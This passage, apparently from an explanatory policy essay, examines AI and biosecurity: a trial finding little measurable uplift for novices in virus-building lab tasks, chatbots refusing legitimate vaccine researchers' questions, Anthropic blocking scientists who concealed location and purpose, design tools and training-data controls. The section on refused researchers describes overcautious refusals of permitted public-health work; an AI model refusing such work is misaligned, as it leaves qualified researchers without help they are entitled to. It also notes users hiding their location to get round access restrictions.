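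The best evidence on whether any of this is necessary comes from a randomised trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that imitate the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they used was harmless. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

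Four of the 77 people with the models finished the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference was not significant, and two more successes in the first group would have reversed the order.

The other results lean slightly towards the models. People who had them did better on four of the five tasks. On one of these, growing cells, 69% succeeded with the models and 55% without, a difference that just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that the models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range is 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 means that the models made people less likely to succeed.

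So few people succeeded that the trial was too small to settle the question. Even if the models had doubled the odds of finishing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with the models and 12% without, greatly overestimating both how well novices would do and how much the models would help them.

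Practical skill seems to have been the main obstacle. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any one model, perhaps because a video shows what a healthy dish of cells looks like. The same models score well on written biology tests, so a high test score, such as GPT-Rosalind-6's, doesn't by itself show that a novice could do the work with the model's help.

Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. The models date from mid-2025, and newer ones may not share some of their weaknesses. For example, the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and OpenAI reported that GPT-Rosalind's most notable gain over GPT-5.4 on a standard set of research tasks was on that kind of problem. Participants had only four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded a photo of their work. On the other hand, the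 organisers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and simplified some tasks, while a real attacker would have to find the materials and combine the steps.

The trial also studied novices working alone, so it provides little evidence about CB-2 or about how much a model would help a trained biologist. Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models. Any new trial would probably be out of date by the time it was published, since this paper appeared six months after the last laboratory session. Repeating the trial every year would at least show whether the gap between the two groups is growing.

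### Researchers who are refused

A chatbot's refusal to discuss dangerous viruses doesn't affect most people, but it hinders those who work on vaccines. Vesti.bg's *Твърде опасен за хора?*, a Bulgarian version of a TIME article, gives the example of questions about which mutations help the COVID-19 virus spread. A public-health laboratory has good reasons to ask these questions, but many chatbots refuse to answer them. A researcher with access to only the weaker model may miss things that a rival at an approved company finds.

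The trial gives this complaint some support. If novices gain little from the models, refusing all advanced questions prevents little harm by novices. Experts can judge and use a model's answers better than novices can, so they lose the most when safeguards refuse users without vetting them.

Developers reply that they can't tell the two kinds of expert apart by their questions. James Diggans, who is responsible for biosecurity at the DNA-synthesis company Twist Bioscience, told TIME that the refusals were frustrating but the right decision. In September Anthropic disclosed that it had blocked several scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*). One wanted help with a grant proposal to modify a virus and study how it spreads and avoids the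 immune system. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* notes that such research can be legitimate, and that Anthropic couldn't establish what the scientists intended.

Anthropic acted because the scientists combined sensitive work with concealment. Acting on that combination is a sensible rule but an imperfect one. Some had hidden their location to get round Anthropic's geographical restrictions, but an honest virologist in an excluded country would have to do the same, so this is weak evidence of bad intent. They had also disguised the purpose of their work, which is harder to excuse.

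Vetting answers most of the complaint if qualified researchers can get through it quickly. Large companies can, but a scientist at a small institute outside the United States can't use OpenAI's academic plan and may have no suitable business agreement. Rosalind Biodefense accepts applicants from any country, but only for defensive projects. Gaps in access matter for defence because an outbreak can start anywhere, and the first laboratory to see it may not have an account.

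### Design tools and training data

Restrictions on chatbots don't cover biological design tools, which are specialised models that predict how proteins or DNA will behave and propose new ones. OpenAI compared GPT-Rosalind-5.5 with a free program on one DNA-design task and found that its own model did significantly worse. For that task, anyone with the right skills could already download a better tool than the model OpenAI was restricting.

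The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit that also works on biological risks, has proposed managed access for such tools, meaning that developers would control who can use them according to the risk. This resembles the trusted-access programmes, but the developers are often university groups without staff to check applicants. They also have good scientific reasons to publish their models, since other researchers need to check the results. A shared service that hosted the riskiest tools and vetted users for all of them would spare each group the work, but it couldn't recall tools that people have already downloaded. The restrictions on chatbots still help a little, because a good general model makes specialised tools easier for a beginner to use.

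Another proposal, backed by over 100 scientists, is to set stricter limits on training AI with sensitive biological data, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). The results for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 fit the idea that the choice of training data matters. OpenAI added training for beneficial life-sciences work but none specifically on virology, and the model matched or beat GPT-5.5 on every risk test except the one about virology. This is only one comparison, and both models had already learned a good deal of biology.

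Controls on data could also limit open-weight models, because developers can't train on measurements they don't have. No vetting scheme can do this. The controls would come too late for data already published, which someone could add to an open-weight model by fine-tuning, much as the outside evaluator does with OpenBrain's model in *AI 2027*. They would therefore work best on new experiments with the most dangerous pathogens, which are a small part of biology, and approved researchers could still apply to see the results. A state with its own laboratories could repeat the experiments, but few other groups could.
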